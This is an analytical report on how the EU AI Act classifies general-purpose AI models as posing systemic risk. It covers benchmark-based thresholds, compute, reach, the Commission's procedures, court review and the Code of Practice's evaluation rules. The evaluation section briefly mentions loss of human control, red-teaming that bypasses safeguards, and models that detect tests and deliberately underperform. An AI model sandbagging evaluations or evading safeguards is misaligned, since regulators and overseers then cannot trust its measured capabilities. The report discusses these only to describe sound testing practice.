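The first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the four tests had nothing in common, each component would account for about 25%, so the tests clearly share a factor. But the combined score leaves out almost a third of the variance between models. The three components together explain 93%, compared with 97% in the paper by Ruan and colleagues.

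To test the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the scores, removed tests and removed models. After each change, they compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order changed. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that 23 pairs changed order.

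| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four tests removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four tests removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 randomly chosen models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 randomly chosen models removed | 0.81 |

For noise of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining which is correct. It concludes that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but the annex with the results calls the analysis preliminary and says a more rigorous one is needed.

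The figures show that the overall ranking is stable, but a legal classification depends on which side of the threshold each model falls on. Most of the 528 pairs consist of models so far apart that no reasonable change would reverse their order. If only GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral AI would have a new set of legal duties. Twenty swaps among the weakest models would lower tau more without changing any provider's status.

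A better check is to count the models that move above or below GPT-4o's score. A rough version is to drop one test at a time, keep the published multipliers for the other three, and compare each model with GPT-4o again. At least one model moves every time. Without MMLU-Pro, both Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini score above GPT-4o. Mistral Large also scores slightly higher than GPT-4o without either GPQA Diamond or HumanEval. Without MATH level 5, Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o. Fitting new weights for the three remaining tests might reverse the closest of these results, but the models that move are the same ones whose classification was already uncertain because of sampling error.

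The choice of tests matters more than how their scores are weighted. The study also describes a simplified version, in which each test counts for a quarter of the score. GPT-4o then averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, and all 33 models get the same classification as under PCA, with nine at or above the threshold. The average is also far easier to explain to a court, and an error in one model's data can't change another model's score. Unless a larger set of tests gave a different result, a regulator would have little reason to prefer PCA.

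Even a better version of the method might not be what the law requires. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the method's interpretability has "not been fully demonstrated", and they don't consider whether it is a suitable tool under Article 51. They recommend that any policy based on the method let better techniques replace it.

### The tiered shortcut

Running every test on every model would waste money on models far below the threshold, so the proposal screens models in stages, with cutoffs that are only illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The others are tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only the models that remain go through the other tests, including the expensive agent tests, and receive a combined score.

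In the trial, the first step would release 19 of the 33 models. The second step releases a model that scores below "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean missing both cutoffs or only one. Of the 14 remaining models, Llama 3.1 70B misses both. Llama 3.1 405B misses the first with 35.9% and passes the second with 45.2%, and Claude 3 Opus does the reverse. Either 11 or 13 models would therefore go on to the last step. Here the ambiguity affects only how much testing is needed, since both borderline models end up well below GPT-4o. No model above the line is released early under either reading.

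The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which would probably have been above the line if the test had worked. It leaves at the first step because of its faulty MMLU-Pro score of 49.9%. With the scores DeepSeek reported for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and only DeepSeek-V3's scores on the other two tests, it would have a combined score of about 2.5 and rank third. The shortcut would also have hidden the error, because a model that leaves at the first step never takes GPQA Diamond, where the failure was obvious.

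A regulator could fix this with little extra work by requiring a second benchmark, or a check for missing answers, before any release. It would also have to replace the first test from time to time. Scores on MMLU-Pro are now close to the ceiling, so a cutoff of 65% would release hardly any recent model, and a cutoff high enough to be useful would have to separate models with very similar scores.

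### Test scores and training compute

The combined scores can be used to compare the Act's compute threshold with a measure of capability. Because the trial had faults, a second measure is useful. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. The curve rises at lower capability for easy benchmarks and at higher capability for hard ones. The ECI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as enough other results overlap. Each model needs results from at least four benchmarks.

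The index has an arbitrary scale with no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The table shows four models for which compute and the trial give different results, with GPT-4o for comparison. The compute estimates and index values come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Trial score | ECI |
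|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.523 | 129.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.942 | 128.7 |
| GPT-4o | No estimate | 0.993 | 128.8 to 129.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.108 | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.827 | 133.0 |

The law presumes that the first two models have high-impact capabilities, but they score below the trial's cutoff. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 score above the cutoff, although they are below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 outscores Llama 3.1 405B on both measures with less than a tenth of the compute.

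The line also depends on the choice of tests. Llama 3.1 405B is clearly below GPT-4o in the trial but level with it on the ECI. The ECI has scores for three dated versions of GPT-4o, and Llama's score falls between those of the first and second. The trial's table lists the model only as "gpt-4o". A legal reference model would need an exact version, with stored answers and settings, or the line could move whenever the developer updated the product.

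These four models were chosen for the disagreement, so they aren't typical. Within one family, more compute usually means more capability. On the ECI, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 115.1, the 70-billion version 125.4 and the 405-billion version 129.0. The relationship weakens between developers and breaks down over time. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^26 operations and scores 137.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released 14 months later, took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth as many, and scores 149.7, which is 12 points higher.

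DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the Act's threshold. Given the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts, the true total could be on either side of it. The model is nearly as capable as GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, but more accurate tests can't settle whether that makes it one of the most advanced models of 2026.

### A fixed line

The Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models could mean the most advanced at a particular date, in which case the authority would choose a reference model once and keep it. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for February 2025 but thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic by July 2025. Switching reference models would have raised the threshold on the ECI from 128.8 to about 142.7.

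The counts below are the minimum number of models each line would cover, based on Epoch AI's model table from about July 2026. They treat updated versions of a model as separate entries. The last two lines are defined by their distance below GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3.

| Line | ECI | Entries at or above the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | More than 100 |
| o1 | 142.7 | At least 60 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | At least 25 |
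| Eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro | 153.3 | At least 17 |
| Five points below GPT-5.5 Pro | 156.3 | At least 6 |

The best argument for a fixed line is that a model's power to do harm depends on what it can do, which a competitor's later release doesn't reduce. If a model in 2024 could help an amateur attack a power grid, a model with the same ability in 2026 can do so too, unless the grid is better protected. A fixed line also lets providers plan years ahead, and a small company knows early on whether it will ever reach the upper tier. The word "recorded" offers some support for a fixed line, since it suggests comparison with results that already exist.

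But the definition contains no date, and the Commission expects the level to change as models improve. A fixed line would also soon cover models that are no longer advanced. Phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, scores 131.0, which is above the GPT-4o line, although it was trained with less than a tenth of the Act's compute threshold. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, 38 points above GPT-4o. With the line fixed at GPT-4o, every model between the two would count as matching the most advanced models, which would be strange.

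### A line that moves with the frontier

The alternative is to set the threshold a certain distance below the most capable current model and move it whenever a more capable one appears. This is closest to the wording of Article 3(64), and it also makes practical sense. Nobody has had time to study the risks of the first models with a new ability, so the authority's few evaluators should concentrate on those models. By the time an ability is common, the authority should know more about its dangers and defenders will have had time to prepare.

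The line would move quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Of the 17 entries within eight points of GPT-5.5 Pro, only GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would stay above a line set eight points below GPT-6 Astra. The other 15 would have fallen below it by September without any change to the models.

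The line would also depend on small and uncertain differences. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, which is wider than either of the two distances in the table. Part of that uncertainty may affect all models alike, so comparisons between models could be more precise than the individual scores. Epoch AI explains that scores may also shift slightly as new data arrive, even for models with no new results. A provider could reasonably object to a classification that resulted from tests of another provider's model.

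A more serious problem is that, with a line five points below the leader, the best open-weight models might never enter the upper tier. Epoch AI finds that these models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by four months, or eight points on average. Nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded. Leaving them out is acceptable if systemic risk comes mainly from new abilities, but if it comes from abilities that are widely available and uncontrolled, the line excludes some of the models that matter most.

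The Act partly addresses this, because the Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent even if its capabilities are not. This makes a moving threshold easier to defend, since the threshold doesn't have to identify every dangerous model by itself. But the Commission would have to find and justify each exception.

### Updating every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a compromise in which the authority keeps the threshold, the basket and the test instructions fixed for six months and then revises them all. Each new threshold should fall between the scores of the weakest model that still counts as "most advanced" and the strongest one that doesn't. They accept that models may drop out of the group when the threshold rises. The authority can apply this rule only if it already knows which models count as "most advanced".

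The argument for this approach is that the threshold would be both up to date and known to providers. A provider could look it up, run the published tests and get a result that stayed valid for a few months. The authority would have time to check the table and repeat doubtful runs, which it would not have if the threshold changed with every release.

At 14 points a year, the frontier would still move seven points in the six months between updates, almost the whole gap between closed and open-weight models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks, so a threshold would typically outlast three or four leaders. Raising the threshold automatically at a set rate would not be reliable either, because progress on the index almost doubled in speed in April 2024, according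 to Epoch AI.

Fixed dates would also encourage providers to time their releases. A company whose model was slightly above the old threshold and below the expected new one could avoid the upper tier by waiting a few weeks. Each update may also change the tests, so a score of 1.0 in January might not mean the same thing as 1.0 in July. The authority could link the two scales by running several older models on both baskets of tests, which is how exam boards often keep grades comparable from year to year.

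Despite these problems, a regularly updated line fits the Act best. A permanent line leaves out the comparison in the definition, and a line that moves with every release gives providers no stable rule to follow. How far below the leader to set the line is a judgment about risk and cost. In mid-2026, a line five points below the leader would have covered a handful of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A line eight points below would have added models from Google, Meta and xAI, and narrowly excluded the strongest Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 152.7.

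## Who decides, and how a classification is contested

A model can enter the upper tier because its provider notifies the Commission or because the Commission designates it. The route determines who bears the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is close. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to prove that the model doesn't belong in the tier, while the Commission has to justify its own designations. This can lead to odd results. Meta would bear the burden for Llama 3.1 405B, while the Commission would bear it for DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model.

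### Notification and the evidence for a rebuttal

Under Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider files the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

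The provider may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this applies to models that do have high-impact capabilities. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept the simpler argument that the model lacks those capabilities. They rely on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models.

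A provider making this argument should include what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A provider can forecast results by training smaller models, plotting their scores against compute and extending the curve to the planned model's compute. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission doesn't say which benchmarks to run or under what conditions, so the provider can choose the tests but can't be sure the Commission will find them convincing.

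The standard is high, because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations starts from a better position than one whose model used 4 × 10^25. A model with Llama 3.1 405B's score of 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 38 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which should be enough to rebut the presumption under almost any interpretation. A provider whose model is within the margin of error of the cutoff would probably lose, because the provider has to remove the doubt.

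Timing makes a rebuttal harder. Providers have to submit their arguments with the notification, which usually comes before the main training run, so they may have only a forecast. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Suppose a provider expects its model to score 150 on the index in six months, the current leader scores 157, and the line is eight points below the leader, at 149. The model is one point above the line. If the leading score rises by seven points in those six months, in keeping with the recent trend, the line will be at 156 when the model is finished, six points above the model's score.

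A provider has much less room to argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. It can't rely on safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risks, so the provider would have to point to something in the model itself. For example, it might argue that its video generator is among the best of its kind but can't write text, produce code or operate software.

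### What happens after the decision

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A provider with a good case may therefore have to evaluate and secure its model for months as though it had lost. The effects of each decision differ, according to the Commission's guidelines and the text of the article:

| Decision | When the upper-tier duties apply | What the provider can do next |
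|---|---|---|
| The Commission rejects the provider's arguments | From when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | Go to court |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | Until the provider learns of the acceptance | Market the model without the upper-tier duties, but notify again if the facts change substantially |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider should have notified | From when the model met the condition | Go to court; the provider also risks a fine |
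| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | From when the provider learns of the designation | Go to court, or request reassessment after six months |

Only the last group has an express right to reassessment. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and it can ask again six months after an unsuccessful request. Progress by other models could be such a reason. If the Commission designated a model because its capabilities were level with the line, and the line rose with the leading score, the model would be about seven points below the line by the time of the first request.

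A provider that crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption has no equivalent right, even if its model falls just as far behind. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that compares a model with the most advanced ones. It also makes the six-monthly threshold updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose less useful, because a model that dropped below the new threshold would have no clear way to leave the tier. The provider could probably ask the Commission to reconsider because of substantial new facts, as EU administrative law generally allows, but the outcome would be less predictable than under a written procedure.

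The European Commission can reverse an acceptance if important facts change or if the provider's information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. It can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII. For example, a provider whose case was accepted on a forecast of 140 would have to notify the Commission again if the finished model scored 155.

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Other providers could test their own models against those on the list. But it would also include models that entered through the compute presumption or because of their impact on the market, so it would not be limited to the most advanced models.

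### Designation and the number of users

The Commission makes designations under Article 52(4) using the criteria in Annex XIII, not all of which concern capability. One is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the annex presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically place a model in the upper tier, because the Commission must still decide whether its impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities.

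*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines how a regulator could use reach as a criterion without testing what a model can do. It belongs to the same JRC collection as the proposals on compute and benchmarks. The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A person who types a question into a chatbot counts, but one who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not. Without this limit, almost every internet user would count towards the reach of the major models.

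The risks that concern Röttger and colleagues come mainly from bias. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation, for instance, may have a negligible effect on one user but could shift public opinion if it has millions. It doesn't need to be among the most capable models to do this. They think such harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly occurring already.

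They propose monthly reports from every company that gives many people access to a model, including companies that host someone else's. Each company would count three groups:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that do so without registration
- customers who do so through a programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software

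The authority would then add up the figures for each model. Suppose a developer reports 3 million users of its own app and 2,000 API customers, and one of those customers reports 400,000 users of a product built on the model. The total is 3,402,000, including 400,000 users whom a count of only the developer's customers would have missed. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect this to have little effect.

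Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, search traffic and press coverage as substitutes because these measure popularity rather than use. Surveys would also work poorly because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The study sets no exact thresholds, because nobody has the data to do so. It suggests that companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might become relevant to classification once a model has millions. Reporting could start several months before the authority sets the final thresholds.

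The proposal avoids most of the problems of capability tests, since a user count doesn't depend on prompts or leaked questions. But the study counts users of each exact model version, whereas the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as one model. A provider that replaced its model every two months could appear to have much less reach under the study's approach. The count also leaves out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, although the researchers doubt that this would change the totals much. They don't address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

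The better reading of the Act is that a model can be classified by reach alone, with equivalent impact as an alternative to capability. Otherwise, the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would be redundant. Annex XIII and recital 111 also suggest this reading, and the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or others "that have an equivalent impact". But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission relies on this when it lets providers rebut the presumption. If a model without those capabilities can't pose a systemic risk, a popular but mediocre model can't pose one either. A provider designated only for its user numbers would therefore have a serious argument to take to court.

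### What each body can settle

The AI Office handles notifications and evidence, but the Commission takes the decisions. Other bodies can influence or limit those decisions:

| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, including the AI Office | Accept or reject arguments, designate models, adopt delegated acts | Give a binding interpretation of the Act |
| Scientific panel | Send qualified alerts; advise on classification and test methods | Classify a model |
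| JRC | Supply research and help run the panel's secretariat | Set a threshold or approve a benchmark |
| Parliament and Council | Block a delegated act or revoke the power to adopt one | Rewrite a delegated act or decide a single case |
| EU courts | Interpret the Act, annul decisions, change fines | Design a new test for the Commission |

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times, they had held their first meeting by the time enforcement began in August. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists advice on classification and evaluation methods among the panel's core tasks. The panel therefore seems well placed to act as the multidisciplinary expert group that Hobbhahn and colleagues want to oversee benchmark selection.

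*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. A qualified alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 votes if the panel is full. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for corrective measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. Designation isn't on this list, so it would be a separate decision by the Commission.

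The panel's access to evidence also depends on the AI Office. The member in charge of a task can request information from a provider only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office may refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, only that member and up to two colleagues working on the task see the documents. The other members may then have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential test results behind it. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make it difficult for the panel to act as a check on the AI Office when it has overlooked a model.

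Panel members can start work on an alert themselves, and public benchmark results may be enough to justify one. The Commission has other ways to learn of models that providers haven't notified it about. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other providers' models.

### Delegated acts and the low priority of the criteria

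The Commission's decision on whether to name official benchmarks is political as well as technical. Besides its power over thresholds and benchmarks under Article 51(3), the Commission can specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII under Article 52(4). Before using either power, it must consult experts from the member states under Article 97. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To block an act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can only accept or reject the act as a whole, so neither can replace one benchmark with another.

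The internal Commission note from February 2026 appears to treat the two powers differently. It kept the threshold review among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, along with energy reporting and codes of practice. LexisNexis doesn't name the legal basis for the criteria, but they are probably those in Annex XIII. The top priority was the act on enforcement procedure, which had a deadline because the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. The Act sets no date for the criteria, and a provider would find it hard to sue the Commission for failing to act, since the Commission may decide when an update is necessary.

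The delay matters most for models below the compute threshold. If the criteria were more precise, their providers would know how much weight the Commission gives to benchmark scores, autonomy or user numbers. The Commission can still designate a model without such criteria, but it has to explain in each decision how it applied a list of broad factors, and the first provider affected will have little warning of the result.

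The consolidated Article 51 of 27 July 2026 lists no benchmarks, but a separate act adding some might not appear there. The European Commission's page for the article links only to the guidelines, and its page for Article 52 links to no list of models and mentions no designation. This is weak evidence that no such act or designation existed by then, since the Commission could publish them elsewhere. The objection period makes a new official benchmark list unlikely before the end of 2026. An act adopted in early October would normally take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and the Council both said sooner that they would not object. Designations have no objection period, so the Commission could issue one at any time.

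### A leading model below the threshold

Suppose a model trained with half the compute specified in Article 51(2) matches the leading models on every well-known benchmark. Article 52(1) seems to require its provider to notify the Commission. The duty applies when a model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. If notification were required only above the threshold, the legislators could have referred to Article 51(2) instead.

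The purpose of the rule supports this reading, because capable models trained with little compute are the ones the AI Office is most likely to miss. The summary on the European Commission's page for Article 52 also treats the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as separate triggers, although it is marked as not legally binding.

The Commission's guidelines, however, tie the duty to the compute thresholds alone until a delegated act provides otherwise. Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, offers some support for this because it refers to a model meeting "the requirements that lead to the presumption", and only compute currently leads to one. The Commission's instructions on submitting documents likewise list notifications under Article 51(2) but not Article 51(1)(a).

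Another objection is based on legal certainty, the general principle of EU law that people must be able to find out what a rule requires of them, especially if they can be fined for breaking it. A provider below the threshold has no official benchmark, reference model or test conditions, so it can't tell which score would start the two-week period. A provider could also avoid learning that it had a duty by not running the tests, which would make the rule hard to enforce fairly.

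The objection is strong for a borderline model. In the JRC trial, dropping a single test moved Mistral Large above GPT-4o. A regulator could hardly fine a provider for choosing the wrong set of tests when no official set existed. The objection is much weaker if a model leads on every serious benchmark and its provider advertises it as the best in the world. The provider would then know that any suitable test would give the same result.

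The text therefore supports a duty to notify in the clear case, but while the guidelines remain as they are, EU courts are unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to notify. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the courts generally hold the Commission to its own published rules unless it gives good reasons for departing from them. The Commission could avoid this problem by designating the model under Article 52(4), since the duties would then begin only when the provider learned of the decision.

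This doesn't fully solve the provider's problem, because on the Commission's reading the model is already in the upper tier, even if nobody has to report it. The provider might therefore already have to comply with Article 55, although the same legal-certainty objection applies to a fine for failing to do so. A cautious provider could voluntarily send the AI Office its benchmark results and ask for its view. This takes little effort and would make it difficult to accuse the provider of hiding the model.

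### Review by the courts

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a rejection or designation. The provider has two months to file, plus a short allowance for distance, so it can't wait for the six-month reassessment before deciding whether to sue. The duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the Commission has relied on a delegated act, the provider can also argue that the delegated act is unlawful, for example because one of its benchmarks is not an appropriate tool under Article 51.

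The courts decide for themselves what the law means, including whether a model must match the leading models overall or only in one skill. On complex technical assessments, they give the Commission more freedom and look for manifest errors. Even then, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the conclusion.

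Under this standard, a court would probably annul a decision based on a faulty run like DeepSeek-R1's in the JRC trial. It might also object if the Commission treated a difference within the margin of error as proof. It would be less likely to intervene if the Commission chose between two defensible harnesses or ways of averaging scores and explained its choice. The courts have full power to cancel, reduce or increase fines.

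A provider would also need access to the evidence to contest its classification. If the Commission says that its model matches a competitor's, the provider will want to compare the two models' answers question by question. The competitor's answers may be business secrets, and the right of access to the file is subject to confidentiality. A court could accept limiting access to the provider's lawyers and experts, as sometimes happens in EU competition cases. Public benchmarks with published results would reduce the problem, but more questions would leak.

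The closest precedent comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties, if it exceeds certain thresholds for financial size and user numbers. Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* (2024) explains that the company can challenge this presumption, so that the thresholds don't lead to incorrect designations. The provision allowing the challenge uses almost the same words as Article 52(2) of the AI Act, including "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally".

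In September 2023, the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance argued, among other things, that it had no ecosystem of linked services to exploit and that many TikTok users also used other social networks, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*. The General Court dismissed the case in 2024. It found that the Commission had applied the right standard of proof and that its errors in assessing some of ByteDance's arguments did not make the decision unlawful, according to Lawyers Week's *Digital Markets Act*.

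The judgment suggests that an AI provider can't defeat the presumption just by raising doubts or finding a mistake in the Commission's reasoning. But the requirement that arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question is in the text of the Digital Markets Act, whereas for AI it appears only in the Commission's guidelines. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has set a stricter test than the legislators did. The Commission could reply that Article 52 is already demanding, because it requires the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk.

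The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission open a market investigation as a second stage if a company's arguments are strong enough. Article 52 has no such stage, so the Commission should examine the evidence more fully before it rejects a provider's arguments. The presumptions differ too, because user numbers are part of what makes a platform powerful, while compute is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. Errors in the Commission's assessment may also matter more, because a single faulty test could change the result when scores are close.

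The precedent may not be final, because ByteDance appealed and the Court of Justice has held a hearing, which Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* describes. It also doesn't offer a quick remedy. ByteDance sued in November 2023, and the General Court agreed to an expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), but the judgment still took eight months. At the recent rate of progress, the leading score on the Epoch index would rise by about nine points in that time. A provider could therefore spend the whole case complying with duties for a model that was no longer near the frontier.

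## What the Code of Practice asks of a sound evaluation

Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider must evaluate it for systemic risk, even while contesting the classification in court. The Commission has endorsed much more detailed guidance on these evaluations than on classification. This guidance is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

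The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. For providers that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

### The kinds of test

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Depending on the risk, the signatory tests the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) or effects. The chapter lists these methods as examples:

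| Method | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Question sets and benchmarks | Ask fixed questions and score the answers |
| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job, such as finding a flaw in a program |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the model misbehave or get past its safeguards |
| Human uplift studies | Compare people who use the model with people who don't |
| Model organisms | Train a model to have a harmful trait, then study it |
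| Simulations | Place the model in an artificial setting, such as a mock company network |
| Proxy evaluations | Use a harmless substitute for classified material |

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, explains that a human uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task compared with the status quo, such as internet access. That measurement is close to what a regulator wants to know about misuse, but a convincing study needs many participants. Suppose 10 of 40 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 18 of another 40 complete it with the internet and the model. The success rate rises from 25% to 45%, but the 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 20.4 points, so the result could be due to chance.

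Signatories must choose methods that suit the model and the risk. They must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so they can't rely on fixed benchmarks alone. The full requirements apply to the assessment before release and to later full assessments, for example after a major change to the model. During development, signatories can run lighter tests that don't have to meet these requirements.

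### Validity and reproducibility

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the drafters divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. Signatories can show this with large enough samples, statistical tests, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of the model's outputs, and checks that test questions haven't leaked into training data. DeepSeek-R1's missing answers in the JRC trial are a clear failure of internal validity, as are the SWE-bench Verified tests that rejected correct solutions.

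External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code of Practice suggests that providers document the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. Documentation alone can't make a test valid, since an accurately documented test can still be unrealistic.

An evaluation is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can support this without publishing dangerous test questions by giving these materials securely to the AI Office. The provider must also send the AI Office a Model Report with all relevant results, an explanation of how it scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

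Five samples are likely to catch a widespread error but can easily miss a rare one. If half of the answers are missing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will reveal it. If 5% are faulty, the chance is only 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The three criteria predate the Code. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, proposed them with a fourth, portability, when no standards existed for the evaluations that the Act requires. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help evaluators meet the three criteria, from test design to documentation. They draw on statistics, psychology, economics and biology, among other fields.

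### Elicitation, safeguards and staff

Signatories must elicit the model's abilities well enough to minimise the risk that a test understates them, including the risk that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, the European Commission's text requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model tools and software equivalent to those it is expected to have in use.

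The first level depends on the risk scenario. Good prompts may be enough to assess what an amateur could do with the model, but testers may have to fine-tune the model and build software around it to assess what a well-funded criminal group could do. For the second level, a provider has to consider how its own products will use the model. It must also consider known uses of similar models, unless it can rule out similar uses of its own model.

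Testers must also assess how well the model's safeguards work, including when someone tries to remove or bypass them. In the Model Report, the provider compares the systemic risks when safeguards are in place to those of the fully elicited model. Testing only the public version isn't enough for this comparison, because a refusal may hide an ability that an attacker could unlock.

The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. For example, its members might have a PhD or equivalent research experience, have developed a recognised evaluation method for the risk, or have three years of relevant work experience. The team also needs suitable access to the model, which may include its internal calculations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for an evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. The provider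 has to supply enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Signatories must normally also use independent outside evaluators, who should get adequate resources too.

### The meaning of "state of the art"

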